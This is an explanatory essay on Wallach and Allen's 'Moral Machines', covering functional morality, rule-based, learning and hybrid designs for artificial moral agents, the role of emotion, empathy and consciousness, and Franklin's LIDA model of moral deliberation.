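# Wallach and Allen's Moral Machines on emotions, empathy and consciousness in artificial moral agents

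## Functional morality and the three ways to build a moral machine

Machine ethics is the study of how to build computers and robots that take moral considerations into account when they choose what to do. Wendell Wallach, of Yale University's Interdisciplinary Center for Bioethics, and Colin Allen, a philosopher of science and mind then at Indiana University, surveyed the young field for general readers in *Moral Machines: Teaching Robots Right from Wrong* (2009). They call such computers and robots artificial moral agents, or AMAs. They argue that society already needs machines with some basic ethical sensitivity, even if full moral agency is a long way off, and that the standard ethical theories do not seem adequate for building them.

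Allen became interested in the subject when a leading AI researcher listed topics on which philosophers could help, including how to make a machine behave ethically. In *Morality and Artificial Intelligence*, a 2010 interview, Allen recalls asking at first whether a computer could calculate what Kant's or Bentham's theory requires. By the time of the book, this had become the more practical question of how to make the machines that people were already building morally better. He says that most machines that were making harmful decisions had no means of taking the harm into account.

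Designers often cannot foresee those decisions. In *Why Machine Ethics?*, Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006) attribute this to how complex systems are built. Hundreds of engineers at different companies build separate modules, and nobody may understand how the whole system will respond to a stream of new inputs. Allen experienced a mild case after driving from Texas to California without using a particular credit card. When he tried to buy fuel with it near the Pacific coast, the card company's computer flagged his account as suspicious because it had no record of purchases along the way. A phone call to a human agent resolved the problem. Allen, Wallach and Smit then ask how people would feel if an automated medical system denied a relative a life-saving operation. Nobody would blame the machine, any more than they would blame a toaster that catches fire, but the patient would still be harmed.

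### From operational to functional morality

Wallach and Allen say a machine has operational morality when its designers can foresee every situation it will meet and decide in advance what it should do in each. A machine in more open settings needs functional morality, the capacity to assess and respond to moral considerations itself. In *The Conscience Of The Machine* (2009), Wallach places the threshold where engineers can no longer predict how the system will behave with new inputs. The far end of the scale is full moral agency, which a being has when others can properly hold it responsible for what it does, as they can a normal adult.

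A machine's place on this scale depends on its autonomy (how far it acts without human oversight, and among how many options) and its sensitivity to the moral features of a situation. A machine can have much of one and little of the other. A program that advises doctors on informed consent has some sensitivity and almost no autonomy, while the credit card computer had autonomy and no sensitivity. High autonomy with little sensitivity is the dangerous combination, and Allen thought in 2010 that autonomy was growing while few researchers worked on sensitivity. He also warned against treating the stages as strict categories.

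Functional morality is a standard of performance that a machine meets by detecting what matters morally and choosing well. It does not require feeling, understanding or free will. Allen, Wallach and Smit disagreed about whether a computer with the right program could have a mind, but they agreed that work on acceptable behaviour could go ahead whatever the answer. In *Artificial Morality* (2005), they describe the goal as designing agents that "act as if they are moral agents". Allen did not want to wait because military planners were already funding battlefield robots and research into whether such robots could follow the Geneva Conventions. That question is urgent whether or not the robots are conscious. Whether such behaviour amounts to real morality is also disputed.

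Postponing the question of what a machine is does not establish that a machine without feelings or awareness could behave well, because good behaviour might depend on them. The 2006 article leaves this open, on the view that only trying to build AMAs will show how closely a machine can approximate ethical behaviour without such faculties.

### Three designs for a driverless train

The same article begins with the trolley problem, which the philosopher Philippa Foot introduced in 1967. A runaway trolley will kill five workers unless the driver steers it onto a branch line, where it will kill one. When the article was written, driverless trains were already common at airports and had begun to appear in the London, Paris and Copenhagen metros. The article calls them "ethically oblivious" and asks whether a train that detected five railway workers on one track and a child on the other should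 take the difference into account.

In a top-down design, the designer supplies a moral theory or a set of rules, such as utilitarianism, Kant's categorical imperative or Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, and the machine uses it to rank the options. The ethical commitments are explicit, and the machine can report the rule behind a decision. But rules conflict. Asimov's first law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. Suppose the train runs on this law. Steering on to the branch injures the child, staying on course lets five workers die, and the law forbids both. A designer can soften the rules so that one duty may give way to another, but then needs a way to weigh them. Allen (2011), in *The Future of Moral Machines*, denies that any general higher principle can decide between conflicting rules of thumb.

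A theory with a single principle avoids conflicts between principles but requires more calculation. A utilitarian train must compare the consequences of each option, and those consequences have no natural end. Allen calls this a "computational black hole" because the machine cannot gather and process all the information that its rule makes relevant. Its designer could limit the calculation, for example by counting only deaths in the next minute, but the machine's moral decisions would then depend heavily on the choice of cut-off.

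Wallach points out in *The Challenge of Moral Machines* (2009) that even the short calculation requires knowledge of human psychology. In the illustration, the number of deaths depends on whether the workers will hear the horn and jump clear, and whether the child will do the same or freeze. The train's track map doesn't contain this information. People's moral judgments also depend on more than the number of deaths. Most would divert a train to save five people even if this killed one, but few would push a large man off a bridge into its path to save the same number. A machine that only minimised deaths would therefore sometimes do what most people think is wrong.

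A bottom-up design starts without explicit rules of conduct. The designer supplies a learning system, an environment for it to explore and a reward for praiseworthy behaviour, or, in the evolutionary version, a population of programs and a fitness test that determines which ones reproduce. The machine tries out actions and becomes disposed towards those that succeed. Wallach (2007), in *Implementing moral decision making faculties in computers and robots*, finds models for this in Aristotle's account of how people acquire virtue and in Piaget's and Kohlberg's stage theories of child development. These systems can respond to new situations with limited information, which rule-based systems do badly.

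Wallach's first worry was that evolution and learning are very slow, even when many generations of artificial agents can mutate and replicate within a few seconds. He saw a partial remedy in educating one system and copying its software into the rest. In 2009 he also judged that learning algorithms fell far short of what very young children do, but machine learning has advanced enormously since then, and that judgement is now dated.

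The objection that the goal is hard to define has held up better. A chess program learns from winning and losing, but it is unclear what would count as winning in ethics. In a separate article, Wallach (2007) asked how anyone would describe the survival of the "most moral". Suppose a railway trains its software on millions of simulated emergencies. Someone still has to decide how to score its choices. If the software loses a point for every death, the designers have reintroduced a crude utilitarianism through the reward. If it gains a point for doing what experienced drivers did, it will learn their mistakes along with their judgement. After a real accident, investigators may be unable to find out why the train took the branch, because particular outcomes of complex learned systems are often hard to explain.

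Marcello Guarini of the University of Windsor trained a simple neural network to classify descriptions such as "Jack kills Jill; many innocents are saved" as acceptable or unacceptable. The results were mixed, and Wallach took them to indicate that a network would probably need top-down principles, both to be accurate and to give any rationale for its verdicts. Stenseke, in a later thesis at Lund University, argues instead for developing moral machines from the bottom up, with close attention to the human practices in which they will operate.

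Wallach and Allen favour a hybrid in which the designer supplies both trained reactions and explicit principles. The machine acts largely from its trained reactions, then reviews the outcome against the principles, and retrains the reactions or reforms the principles if the review goes badly. Allen defends this order on the grounds that no agent can compute all the consequences before it acts, so it must already be disposed to react acceptably, and it often learns only much later that it has damaged someone's welfare or violated a right. Ronald Arkin's architecture for military robots has a component that checks each action just before the robot takes it and another that updates the constraints after a violation. Allen likens his own proposal to the updating component, but Arkin treats the rules of war as known and fixed.

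Principles play a limited role in this scheme. The philosopher Jonathan Dancy, who denies that rules settle what is appropriate from case to case, told Allen in 2011 that a machine need not follow principles if it can pick out the appropriate option. Allen conceded much of this. He suggested that the main role of ethical theories may be to identify dimensions, such as overall well-being or respect for others, for evaluating an action afterwards, and that they need not supply the reasons at the moment of choice.

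A hybrid train would brake, sound its horn and select a track by trained reflex. Later it would review the record, find that it had given no weight to the workers' better chance of escape, and adjust. The review might improve its response to the next emergency, but it would not help the people in the first one. The reflexes therefore have to be fairly sound from the start, and the designer still has to decide what to train them for. Wallach adds that engineers would have to integrate parts built on quite different computational platforms. Allen calls self-revision "a very hard problem" and acknowledges that here the project may become science fiction. Wallach and Allen's own detailed attempt at a hybrid uses LIDA, Stan Franklin's model of human cognition.

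### Danielson's objection

Peter Danielson thinks that Wallach and Allen gave up on top-down design too quickly. He has spent years studying how social values emerge in simulated evolution, so he is not partial to rules. In his review of the book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he quotes its conclusion that top-down ethical theorizing is "computationally unworkable for real-time decisions" and offers as a counterexample a program that gives moral verdicts from an explicit principle.

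Pereira and Saptawijaya (2007), in *Modelling Morality with Prospective Logic*, wrote six versions of the trolley problem as logic programs. They used the principle of double effect, which permits harming someone as a foreseen consequence of an act that leads to a greater good, but not as an intended means to that good. For each case, they entered the facts, the available decisions and the chain of effects from each decision. The software generated the possible scenarios, computed their outcomes and used the principle to choose among them. It permitted throwing the switch, which saves five people and unintentionally kills one, but rejected shoving a man off a footbridge, which saves five by killing him. Its verdicts agreed with those of most people in surveys, even on two very similar cases. Most people think it is permissible to divert the trolley into a heavy object that a man happens to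 be standing in front of, but impermissible to divert it into a heavy man so that his body slows the trolley.

Danielson considers this an engineer's approach. The surveys give the principle an empirical basis that Asimov's laws lack, and people can follow the program's rationale.

The example shows that a moral principle can run on a computer. It is less clear how far the approach extends beyond the six cases, because the programmers did the hardest part. They modelled each case separately and labelled the footbridge death an intentional killing in the code. A real train would have to work out from its sensors which death was a means and which a side effect. Later work reduces the need for such labels a little. The Association for Logic Programming's *Conterfactual in Critical Morality* (2015) describes a test of whether the goal would have failed had the harm not occurred, and applies it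 to the bombing of civilians in wartime. With this test, the label follows from the causal structure of the case, but someone still has to supply that structure. In *Logic Programming Applied to Machine Ethics*, Saptawijaya and Pereira (2015) select moral viewpoints that are amenable to computational modelling. This is a reasonable way to do research, but it doesn't establish how much of moral life can be modelled.

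Another concern is that the program aims to agree with the majority. *The trolley problem*, a post on the forum LessWrong, dismisses the whole effort as encoding human irrationality into a reasoning system. LaCroix (2022), in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, argues more broadly that researchers misapply philosophical thought experiments when they use trolley cases to validate decision-making algorithms. Agreement on six puzzles is also weak evidence of how the program would handle a situation that nobody has described.

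Danielson makes a stronger case for special-purpose moralities. Arkin's military robots can bypass the disputes between ethical theories because they follow the agreed rules of war. An elevator is in effect a driverless train, and it poses no trolley problems because its enclosed shaft keeps people off the track. For a railway with few options and good fences, a short list of rules may well be the best design. Wallach made a similar concession in 2007, when he allowed that one theory can predominate within a single domain, such as cost-benefit reasoning in finance. The remaining disagreement is about machines that move between domains, and the trolley program is of little help there. Its programmers had to foresee each case to write it down, which puts the program closer to operational than to functional morality on Wallach and Allen's scale.

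### What moral reasoning draws on

Wallach and Allen doubt that even a good hybrid would be enough for many of the machines that deal with people. Principles and trained reactions both need a description of the situation, such as who is at risk, who would feel betrayed, or which of two broken promises would hurt more. Wallach argues that people get much of this not from reasoning but from experience, emotions, conscience, a sense of what it is to act in a social world, and a grasp of what others believe and want. They need these especially when values conflict. Philosophers can take them for granted because humans already have them, but an engineer has to build each one.

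The Stoics thought emotion was irrelevant to ethical decisions and dangerous to them. Allen, Wallach and Smit contrast this view with more recent research on emotional intelligence, which suggests that rational behaviour depends on emotional input. If so, a machine could apply acceptable principles without logical error and still weigh them badly. Wallach and Allen use the term "suprarational faculties" for the capacities it would lack, including emotions, embodiment, social skills, a theory of mind and consciousness.

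## Which faculties beyond reasoning a moral machine needs, and when

The list of suprarational faculties varies slightly between publications. Wallach, Allen and Franklin (2011), in *Consciousness and Ethics*, give the fullest version: emotions, a theory of mind, sociability, empathy, an understanding of what symbols mean, an embodied relationship with the environment, and consciousness. They say other capacities may also belong on the list.

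The list comes from looking at people. Wallach later told the Carnegie Council that the subtext of *Moral Machines*, how humans make moral decisions, may have mattered more than its explicit subject. A faculty can therefore be on the list because people rely on it, which doesn't show that a machine must have it. The 2011 paper accepts that AMAs need not always copy human faculties.

### What each faculty contributes

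Suppose a robot in an elderly man's home brings him his evening pills. He says "I've had it" and turns away. The robot has one rule about respecting his wishes and another about protecting his health, but it can't work out from either what he means.

The robot first has to understand what the man said. "I've had it" could mean that he has taken the pills or that he has lost patience. Wallach contrasts the manipulation of symbols with people's understanding of what their choices mean and their consequences. The robot would need enough of that understanding to know what the man is refusing and what a missed dose could do to him.

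Wallach (2007), in an article for a Terasem journal, defines a theory of mind as the capacity to recognise that other people have separate minds, whose intentions and assumptions may differ from one's own. If the man wrongly believes that he took the pills an hour ago, he is not refusing treatment. A robot that could only compare his words with its dispensing record would find that his statement was false, and might mistake his forgetfulness for lying.

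Sociability is the ability to recognise social cues and respond with cues that people understand. A person who turns away may be asking to be left alone, and a robot can respond by stepping back. Wallach thinks sociability matters for more than good manners, because the right action in social situations is often not settled in advance and the people involved work it out as they interact. The man might accept the pills in ten minutes if the robot backs off now.

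Emotion matters in two ways. The robot has to notice whether the man is angry, frightened or confused, and it has to pick out the important facts from the rest. Wallach suggests that people's likes and dislikes, which they revise constantly, determine what seems worth considering when they face a hard decision. He also raises the possibility that the human capacity to reason was built on the emotional system. Empathy, which in these texts means responding to the pain and suffering of others, would lead the robot to give weight to the man's distress itself, apart from its effect on his health. Whether this requires the robot to feel anything is a separate dispute.

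Wallach argues that some moral reasoning requires a body that interacts with the world, so a disembodied computer could not make certain moral decisions. He is less clear about which ones. In the illustration, a body lets the robot loom over the man or catch him if he falls. A robot with long experience of moving among people might also judge better than a text program how people feel when a machine stands too close. But that is a guess about what a robot would learn from experience, and a designer could try to supply the same knowledge as data.

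Consciousness is supposed to matter most when no habitual response fits. The 2011 paper illustrates this with a conjecture by Wallach about evolution. An animal sees a predator too far away to trigger flight. If it keeps watching, it may notice that the predator has just fed or is ready for a nap, and it can go back to feeding its young while checking from time to time. Sustained attention has let it weigh ambiguous information and change its behaviour. Wallach counts this as a moral decision because the animal has to value one thing against another, which is a very broad use of "moral". But the function is clear enough, and a robot could use it when its patient refuses his pills for the first time.

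Engineers usually approach such faculties by breaking them into smaller tasks. Igor Aleksander, for example, proposed five axioms of consciousness, which include the abilities to plan, to imagine and to be aware of being in an external world. Wallach warns that nobody will know whether these are the right pieces until someone combines them into one working system, which he considers the hard part.

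### Whether feeling helps or distorts judgement

Wallach recalls that the Stoic distrust of emotion still dominated moral philosophy when he was growing up. The textbook chapter *How One Should Live* quotes the Stoic description of emotions as "excessive impulses which are disobedient to reason". It also gives Kant's related worry that emotions depend too much on each person's psychological history to be a stable moral motive.

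On this view a computer starts with an advantage, because, as Wallach (2007) notes, it has no greed unless somebody puts it there and no bodily emotions to override its judgement. It might also consider far more options than people do. Herbert Simon, the economist and AI pioneer, argued that people tend to take the first option they feel comfortable with. But Wallach adds that greed may be essential to evolution, so a machine that designers evolved could acquire it.

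Hume held the opposing view, that certain moral sentiments are the foundation of morality. Allen and colleagues illustrate the disagreement with *Star Trek*. Spock, who comes from a people that suppress emotion, sacrifices himself, reasoning that the needs of the many outweigh the needs of the few. Captain Kirk and the crew then risk their own lives for Spock out of personal obligation to a friend. By a simple count of lives, the sacrifice is right and the rescue is probably wrong, so anyone who admires both is relying on something beyond that count. Allen and colleagues conclude that cultivating the right feelings may be essential, but not that people should do whatever feels right.

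Much of the modern case that decisions require emotion rests on Elliot, a patient of the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio. According to Edge's *Caring Machines*, Elliot had damage to his ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, after surgery to remove a tumour. His memory, vocabulary, and mathematical and spatial reasoning survived, but he could no longer make decisions or function in daily life. The article concludes that deciding requires emotion because it requires wanting one outcome more than another.

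Slingerland adds that Elliot also scored well on psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's interview, which measures how well a person can reason through moral dilemmas. This ability did not carry over into practice. The case is therefore good evidence that a person can reason well about morality and still be unable to act on it, which supports Wallach and Allen's argument that reasoning is not enough. But it is weak evidence that moral judgment requires feeling, because Elliot could still reason about morality.

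It also doesn't transfer easily to machines. A chess program ranks its moves and picks one without wanting anything, so a designer can supply at least some of what Elliot lost. It is less clear whether a designed ranking could adjust to new circumstances as well as healthy feelings do.

In experimental psychology, emotion has a large role in moral judgement, but perhaps not an indispensable one. The 2011 paper cites Jonathan Haidt's social intuitionist model, in which emotionally activated intuitions determine most moral behaviour and conscious reasoning much less, and notes that other researchers have since tried to give reasoning back its central role. May and Kumar (2018), in *Moral Reasoning and Emotion*, conclude from the research that reasoning and emotion both influence moral judgement and probably interact, but that it is still unclear how central emotion is.

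Joshua May is more sceptical in his own work. He finds no compelling evidence that the feeling component of an emotion is necessary or sufficient for moral judgement. He accepts that automatic intuitions drive much of moral judgement, but denies that they have to be emotions. Someone who sees a man push to the front of a queue may know at once that this is wrong and become annoyed a moment later, so the speed of the verdict doesn't show that the annoyance produced it. May also thinks there is no sharp line between reason and emotion, which makes it hard to say what either side would have to prove.

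If May is right, the trained reactions in Wallach and Allen's hybrid could function as intuitions without the machine feeling anything. That weakens the case for giving a machine emotions of its own, but it doesn't affect whether the machine must know about other people's emotions.

### Recognising, displaying and having emotions

A machine might recognise an emotion in someone else, display one, or have one, and the arguments for each are different. Wallach says that a financial system can calculate net welfare without emotional intelligence, whereas a service robot in a hospital or home will have to read the emotional states of the people around it. A program that rebalances a pension fund deals only in numbers and needs none of the three abilities. But the need depends on the task, not the industry. If the same firm's software also talks to a frightened customer who wants to sell everything,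 it has to recognise that fear, as a care robot would.

Wallach singles out the ability to read emotions, responses and confusion on people's faces as important for robots that look after the elderly. He says many early systems will not need emotions of their own but may need "affective intelligence", the ability to discern what people feel, want and intend. Rosalind Picard's laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology was already working on such systems in the field of affective computing.

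Recognizing emotions creates moral problems as well as solving them. The ethics review board for Picard's laboratory asked what people should be told before they used a computer that might detect their emotional state. Wallach doubts that people will readily accept a machine that can sense when they are depressed or deceptive, and he thinks acceptance will depend on trust that the machine won't misuse what it learns. For example, a robot that can tell when the man is too tired to argue could choose that moment to bring the pills.

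Displaying emotion matters because people also draw conclusions from a blank face. If a woman winces while a robot is helping her out of bed, the robot can finish the lift without showing sympathy, but she may well conclude that it doesn't care. Some roboticists argue that a machine would struggle to produce the right expression at the right moment unless it had emotions. A robot that convinced its patients without feeling anything would disprove this engineering prediction.

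Whether a machine could or should have emotions is the hardest of these questions. Wallach asks whether they would be purely cognitive or also bodily, and whether a machine that could feel pain would lose some of the benefits of being a computer. In *Moral Machines*, he and Allen look to sensors as a possible foundation for emotions. In a passage quoted by *The putative emergence of emotions from sensory systems* (2018), a critical post on the blog Ratio Juris, they write that cameras, microphones and newer sensors can gather plenty of data, but that mapping the data onto feelings that motivate action is more difficult. They hold that emotions "emerge from a web of inputs from different senses". Here too, they would find out how much of the human emotional range AMAs need by building and testing them.

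The post rejects this whole approach. It attributes to William James and Damasio the idea that emotions are built up from bodily sensation, and it relies on the philosopher P. M. S. Hacker, who argues that both men were confused about what emotions are. It leaves most of the argument to Hacker's book, so the post alone gives a reader who favors Damasio's theory little reason to abandon it. But the post is right that "emerge" does not describe a mechanism. A pressure sensor can detect that something is pressing hard on the robot's arm without the pressure being unwelcome to the robot. Wallach and Allen concede that engineers are a long way from building systems that feel pleasure or pain.

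### How much Wallach and Allen claim

Wallach and colleagues' most modest claim is that a machine working in a constrained domain faces bounded moral demands, and will not need every suprarational faculty and may need none. Wallach thinks, for instance, that lacking a body may not matter for a system that manages driverless trains or investments. The train example is less clear-cut than it looks, because the system may still have to predict how people on the track will react, and so could do without one faculty but still need a little of another.

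They make a stronger claim about machines that deal with people in social settings, which "will need to draw upon an array" of these capabilities. The 2011 paper supports this by listing what such a machine must do besides apply rules. It has to recognise that a situation is ethically significant, pick out the information that matters, judge whether it knows enough and look for more if it doesn't, and work out what others intend, all in the time available. These requirements are convincing for the robot with the pills, but they concern what the machine must do, and it might do it by means quite unlike a person's.

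The claim also applies more widely than it first seems to, because the paper counts any choice as moral if concern for its effects on others influences it. Most of what a household robot does would qualify. The paper is more cautious about empathy, stating that agents that lack it, or that cannot feel pain or pleasure, "may fail" at certain kinds of moral challenge, but that an appropriate response does not always require empathy. It doesn't specify which kinds. Wallach thinks emotions, social skills and awareness are unlikely to produce an adequate AMA unless designers combine them with explicit principles and learning.

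Danielson thinks the focus on human morality is poorly justified. He points out that people already live with lesser moral agents. A dog can learn to follow some rules under some temptations, and its owner remains responsible for it. He expects that experience to be more useful for the foreseeable future than the full human model. He also complains that Wallach and Allen mention the option of alerting a human overseer but don't pursue it, because they define AMAs as autonomous.

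His suggestion would make the care robot much simpler. When the man turns away, the robot could put the pills down and call a nurse, who has all the faculties on the list. But nobody would want it in the house if it called the nurse every time he grumbled. Even with human oversight, it would still need some of those faculties to notice that this refusal was unusual and that he looked confused, not just bored.

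The boldest claim comes from *A Conceptual and Computational Model of Moral Decision Making*, where Wallach, Franklin and Allen write that full moral agency "probably" requires a sense of self, a theory of mind, an appreciation of meaning and at least functional consciousness. They do not argue for each item, and they leave open whether phenomenal consciousness is also needed. The claim concerns a machine's status rather than its performance. In a passage from the book that Wallach (2010) read aloud, he and Allen say that successful AMAs might exist even if nobody could ever hold them responsible, just as chess programs win tournaments without getting the credit. The care robot could therefore lack a self and still treat the man well.

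### Whether a theory of mind depends on feelings and a body

Wallach suggests that a designer may be unable to choose some of these faculties without others, because consciousness, a theory of mind and an understanding of meaning may depend on emotional intelligence, embodiment and social aptitude. If so, nobody could build a machine that understood the man's mistaken belief about his pills without first giving it something like a body and a social life.

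When Wallach made the suggestion, the best support for it came from robotics. Rodney Brooks had built robots in which local sensors and processors triggered simple behaviours directly, without calculating each action from an internal picture of the world. Brooks and his students hoped to work up from these behaviours to social skills. Brian Scassellati, one of the students, was working on a theory of mind for a humanoid robot, modelled on a one-year-old child. The suggestion was a plausible account of how children come to understand others, but no robot had yet confirmed it. Wallach acknowledged that the hard work of integrating such skills, in the hope that higher faculties would emerge, was still to be done.

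Research on psychopathy and autism suggests that understanding what another person believes and responding to what that person feels rely partly on different mechanisms. One might depend on emotion much more than the other, which is some reason to consider the two abilities separately.

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have no bodies and learn largely from text, so they now provide a test that Wallach did not have. Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025), in *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, gave six of them five standard tests, which ask what a person in a described situation is likely to feel or how best to handle the emotion. The models averaged 81 per cent correct, against 56 per cent for the people in the original validation studies. ChatGPT-4, one of the six, then wrote new versions of the tests,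 which proved about as difficult as the originals in studies with 467 human participants. Far more capable models have appeared since.

These results count against the strict view that a system needs a body of its own to answer questions about emotion correctly. They don't show that such knowledge is independent of bodies, because the models learned from text written by people with bodies and feelings. They also don't show whether the models feel anything. A written test also leaves out part of the care robot's job, because it describes the situation in words, while the robot has to recognise the confusion in the man's face and voice.

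A machine may also know the answer and fail to use it. In *Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models*, Riemer and colleagues (2025) distinguish predicting what others will do from adapting to them. They had models play simple repeated games with a partner. Many of the openly available models they tested predicted the partner's behaviour well but struggled to adjust their own play to it, even when the partner followed a very simple policy. Elliot similarly struggled to act on what he could work out, though presumably for different reasons. A care robot with the same weakness might correctly predict that the man will refuse his pills again tomorrow, and still offer them in the same way.

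## How feelings and rules would interact in the LIDA model

Wallach and Allen needed a design in which feelings, rules and learning could all influence one decision. They didn't want to invent one from scratch, so they looked at models other scientists were building for artificial general intelligence, meaning systems that can handle many kinds of task. They wanted to know which suprarational faculties those models could already accommodate. They chose LIDA, a model of human cognition by Stan Franklin, a computer scientist at the University of Memphis, and worked with him to adapt it.

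Wallach and colleagues gave the fullest account of the result in 2010. They wanted to describe moral decision making as a whole, because earlier researchers had tended to stress one element, such as reasoning, sentiment or intuition. They also wanted to show that an agent can make many moral decisions with the same mechanisms it uses to choose a drink or a route to the airport. If they are right, engineers can work on making a general decision-maker sensitive to moral considerations instead of building a separate conscience. They accept that some moral decisions may need additional mechanisms, but they don't try to design them.

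### One cycle of the model

LIDA is based on global workspace theory, which the neuropsychologist Bernard Baars proposed in 1988. In this theory, many specialised processes run in parallel in the brain and compete to put information into a workspace with limited capacity. The workspace then broadcasts the winning information to all the other processes. *A Case for AI Consciousness* (2024) contrasts this with a design in which the specialised parts communicate directly with one another and never pool their information. Broadcast information is conscious in a functional sense, because the whole system can use it to guide action and learning, but whether the system experiences anything is a separate question.

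Franklin's model implements the theory as a repeating cycle. Suppose it controls the care robot whose patient turns away from his evening pills. The cameras and microphones pick up edges, movements and sounds, and the robot's perceptual memory matches them to stored patterns, such as those for a frown and a full pill cup. The matches bring up memories of past events, perhaps that the man refused his pills last Tuesday but took them after a rest. Small special-purpose programs, which Franklin calls codelets, then combine the perceptions and memories into a model of the current situation.

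That model may contain too much to act on at once, so other codelets pick out parts of it and form them into coalitions. One coalition might link the missed dose to the man's heart condition, and another might link the frown to his raised voice. Each coalition has an activation, a number that measures its current strength, and the strongest gains access to the workspace.

The broadcast goes mainly to procedural memory, which stores templates for actions. Each template specifies a context, an action and a likely result. The templates that fit the broadcast become candidates, such as offering the pills again, stepping back or calling a nurse, and a selection mechanism picks one. The robot steps back, and the man's reaction becomes input for the next cycle.

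Wallach and colleagues suggest that a cycle takes about 300 milliseconds in people. Cycles overlap, so five to ten can occur every second, with up to three under way at any moment. Only the broadcasts and the choices of action have to happen one after another. They cite evidence from neuroscience that fits this timing, but say none of it is conclusive.

Some actions begin before a broadcast. When a car cuts in front of a driver, an alarm mechanism can trigger the brake in under 50 milliseconds, before the driver is aware of the danger. At the other extreme, deliberation takes many cycles and may last for seconds or much longer.

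### Feelings as nodes

LIDA's perceptual memory is a network of linked nodes, some representing objects or categories and others representing feelings. Each feeling has its own node with a fixed positive or negative valence, and the node's activation measures how strong the feeling is at that moment. A diver's distress at running out of breath and relief at the first breath have separate nodes. Several feelings can be active at once, like fear and exhilaration on a roller coaster.

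Wallach and colleagues define emotions as feelings with cognitive content. Embarrassment at having said the wrong thing is an emotion because it involves a thought about what one said, whereas the pain of a thorn scratch is only a feeling. They admit the boundary is fuzzy.

A feeling attached to a piece of information raises its activation, which makes the agent more likely to attend to it. If the feeling is part of the broadcast, it also makes some actions more likely than others. Stronger feelings increase learning up to a point, then interfere with it. They can also change how the agent carries out an action, as when an angry person squeezes a soda can too hard. This would matter a good deal in a robot that lifts patients.

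Feelings are the only source of motivation in LIDA, so an agent's values consist largely of the links between its feelings and everything else. If the care robot often attends to a frown together with a negative feeling, the link grows stronger and the robot becomes more inclined to avoid causing frowns. The same process can produce prejudice, because negative feelings may attach automatically to anyone outside the agent's group. This is one reason Wallach and Allen want a hybrid that uses explicit principles to check what the agent has learned to feel.

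### Copying Photoshop

Most decisions, including most moral ones, take a single cycle. New situations tend to lead to deliberation because no stored response fits them. Wallach and colleagues use the example of an employee who has become comfortable with Photoshop at work and feels an urge to copy it onto a home computer. They model what happens next on William James's account of the will, in which some ideas propose an action and others oppose or support it.

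A proposer codelet brings the idea of copying to consciousness, which starts a timer. In the workspace, an association between copying and stealing retrieves the rule "thou shalt not steal" from long-term memory. An objector codelet forms a coalition around the rule. When the objection reaches consciousness, it stops and resets the timer. A supporter codelet then brings up the point that the employee would use the program for company work, and the timer starts again. The next objection is that the employee would also use it for personal projects. If the timer runs out before a new objection arrives, the agent acts on the proposal.

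A rule therefore has no special authority in LIDA. It affects the decision only if something in the situation triggers its retrieval and it is strong enough to reach consciousness, where it competes with everything else.

The argument doesn't go on indefinitely, because a codelet loses some activation each time its idea reaches consciousness and the timer allows less time at each restart. As a deadline approaches, another codelet shortens the timer more quickly. A planned monitoring process would also cut off deliberation that ran too long and choose an option, but nobody had implemented it.

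The following run uses invented numbers to show how these features combine. The proposal to copy starts with a strength of 0.6 and the objection with 0.9, and each loses 0.1 whenever it reaches consciousness. An idea weaker than 0.35 can't reach consciousness because the employee's other concerns are stronger. The objection always takes two cycles to come back.

| Proposal comes to mind | Proposal | Objection | Timer without a deadline | Timer with a deadline |
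|---|---|---|---|---|
| First time | 0.6 | 0.9 | 5 cycles | 5 cycles |
| Second time | 0.5 | 0.8 | 4 cycles | 3 cycles |
| Third time | 0.4 | 0.7 | 3 cycles | 1 cycle |
| Fourth time | 0.3, too weak | 0.6 | none | none |

Without a deadline, the objection returns in time all three times. The proposal then becomes too weak to reach consciousness, and the employee drops the idea. With a deadline, the third timer runs out after one cycle, before the objection can return, and the employee copies the program even though the objection is still much stronger than the proposal.

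Wallach and colleagues accept that time pressure can force a decision before the agent has dealt with every objection, but they expect the most serious prohibitions to hold anyway. In 2011 they wrote that a rule against killing could have very high activation because of its links to shame or fear. An objection based on that rule might come back within a single cycle and block the action. However, this depends on the agent having acquired the right feelings, and the timer gives an advantage to whatever proposal is under consideration.

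Repeated deliberation can turn a rule into an automatic response. If the employee often faces similar temptations, the agent may form a new node for "don't copy software if you don't have a license for it" and link it to negative feelings. The node then becomes part of how the agent perceives the situation and keeps the proposal to copy from arising. Similarly, if the license allows a second copy at home, the agent may deliberate about this once and later make such copies automatically.

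After each action, an expectation codelet draws attention to any difference between the predicted and actual results, and the agent adjusts. This provides the review after the event in Wallach and Allen's hybrid, but the review depends on what the agent predicted. An employee who expected to get away with copying Photoshop, and did, would find no discrepancy to learn from. The agent can learn from moral consequences only if its expectations include them.

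### The role of functional consciousness

The 2011 paper concludes that consciousness, meaning functional consciousness, serves "most if not all" moral decision making. This includes quick judgements as well as deliberation, because even a choice the agent makes unconsciously in one cycle usually draws on a broadcast.

Within LIDA this follows almost directly from the design. Every action except alarms and fully automatic habits depends on a broadcast, so nearly every moral action does too. The claim is therefore about as well supported as global workspace theory is as an account of human thought. We can infer much less from it about machines with a different design. Wallach and colleagues accept that agents without consciousness can make moral decisions in many situations by applying rules to the available information. They expect consciousness to become more important in complex environments,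 where moral decisions take more than applying rules. They leave open whether phenomenal consciousness, or subjective experience, is also needed, as they do for full moral agency.

### What Franklin's team had built

LIDA's predecessor, IDA, was a working program that found new posts for US sailors whose tours of duty were ending. LIDA extended it, notably with several kinds of learning. By 2010 some parts of LIDA were running and others existed only as designs. Wallach and colleagues had not yet designed the mechanism for learning what to pay attention to, which a moral agent would badly need. They had postponed work on language until the rest was complete, and LIDA had no theory of mind. Somebody would also have to design codelets to detect morally relevant information, such as distress in a voice.

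Neither the 2010 nor the 2011 paper reports a test of a moral agent. The Photoshop example describes how such an agent would work if somebody built one. *Graph-Based Self-Healing Tool Routing for Cost-Efficient LLM Agents* (2026) lists several later projects that have applied related ideas to language models, including a LIDA-inspired design by Romero and colleagues and a program that simulates speed dating and hiring. It does not describe any of them as a moral agent.

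Wallach and Allen don't know whether a finished LIDA could cope with complex scenarios, or whether proposers and objectors are too simple to represent real moral conflict. They also call the model morally neutral. A LIDA agent could act on strong impulses without considering anyone else's needs, and they expect teaching it to be considerate to take as much experience as teaching a young adult.

### A robot with a guilt variable

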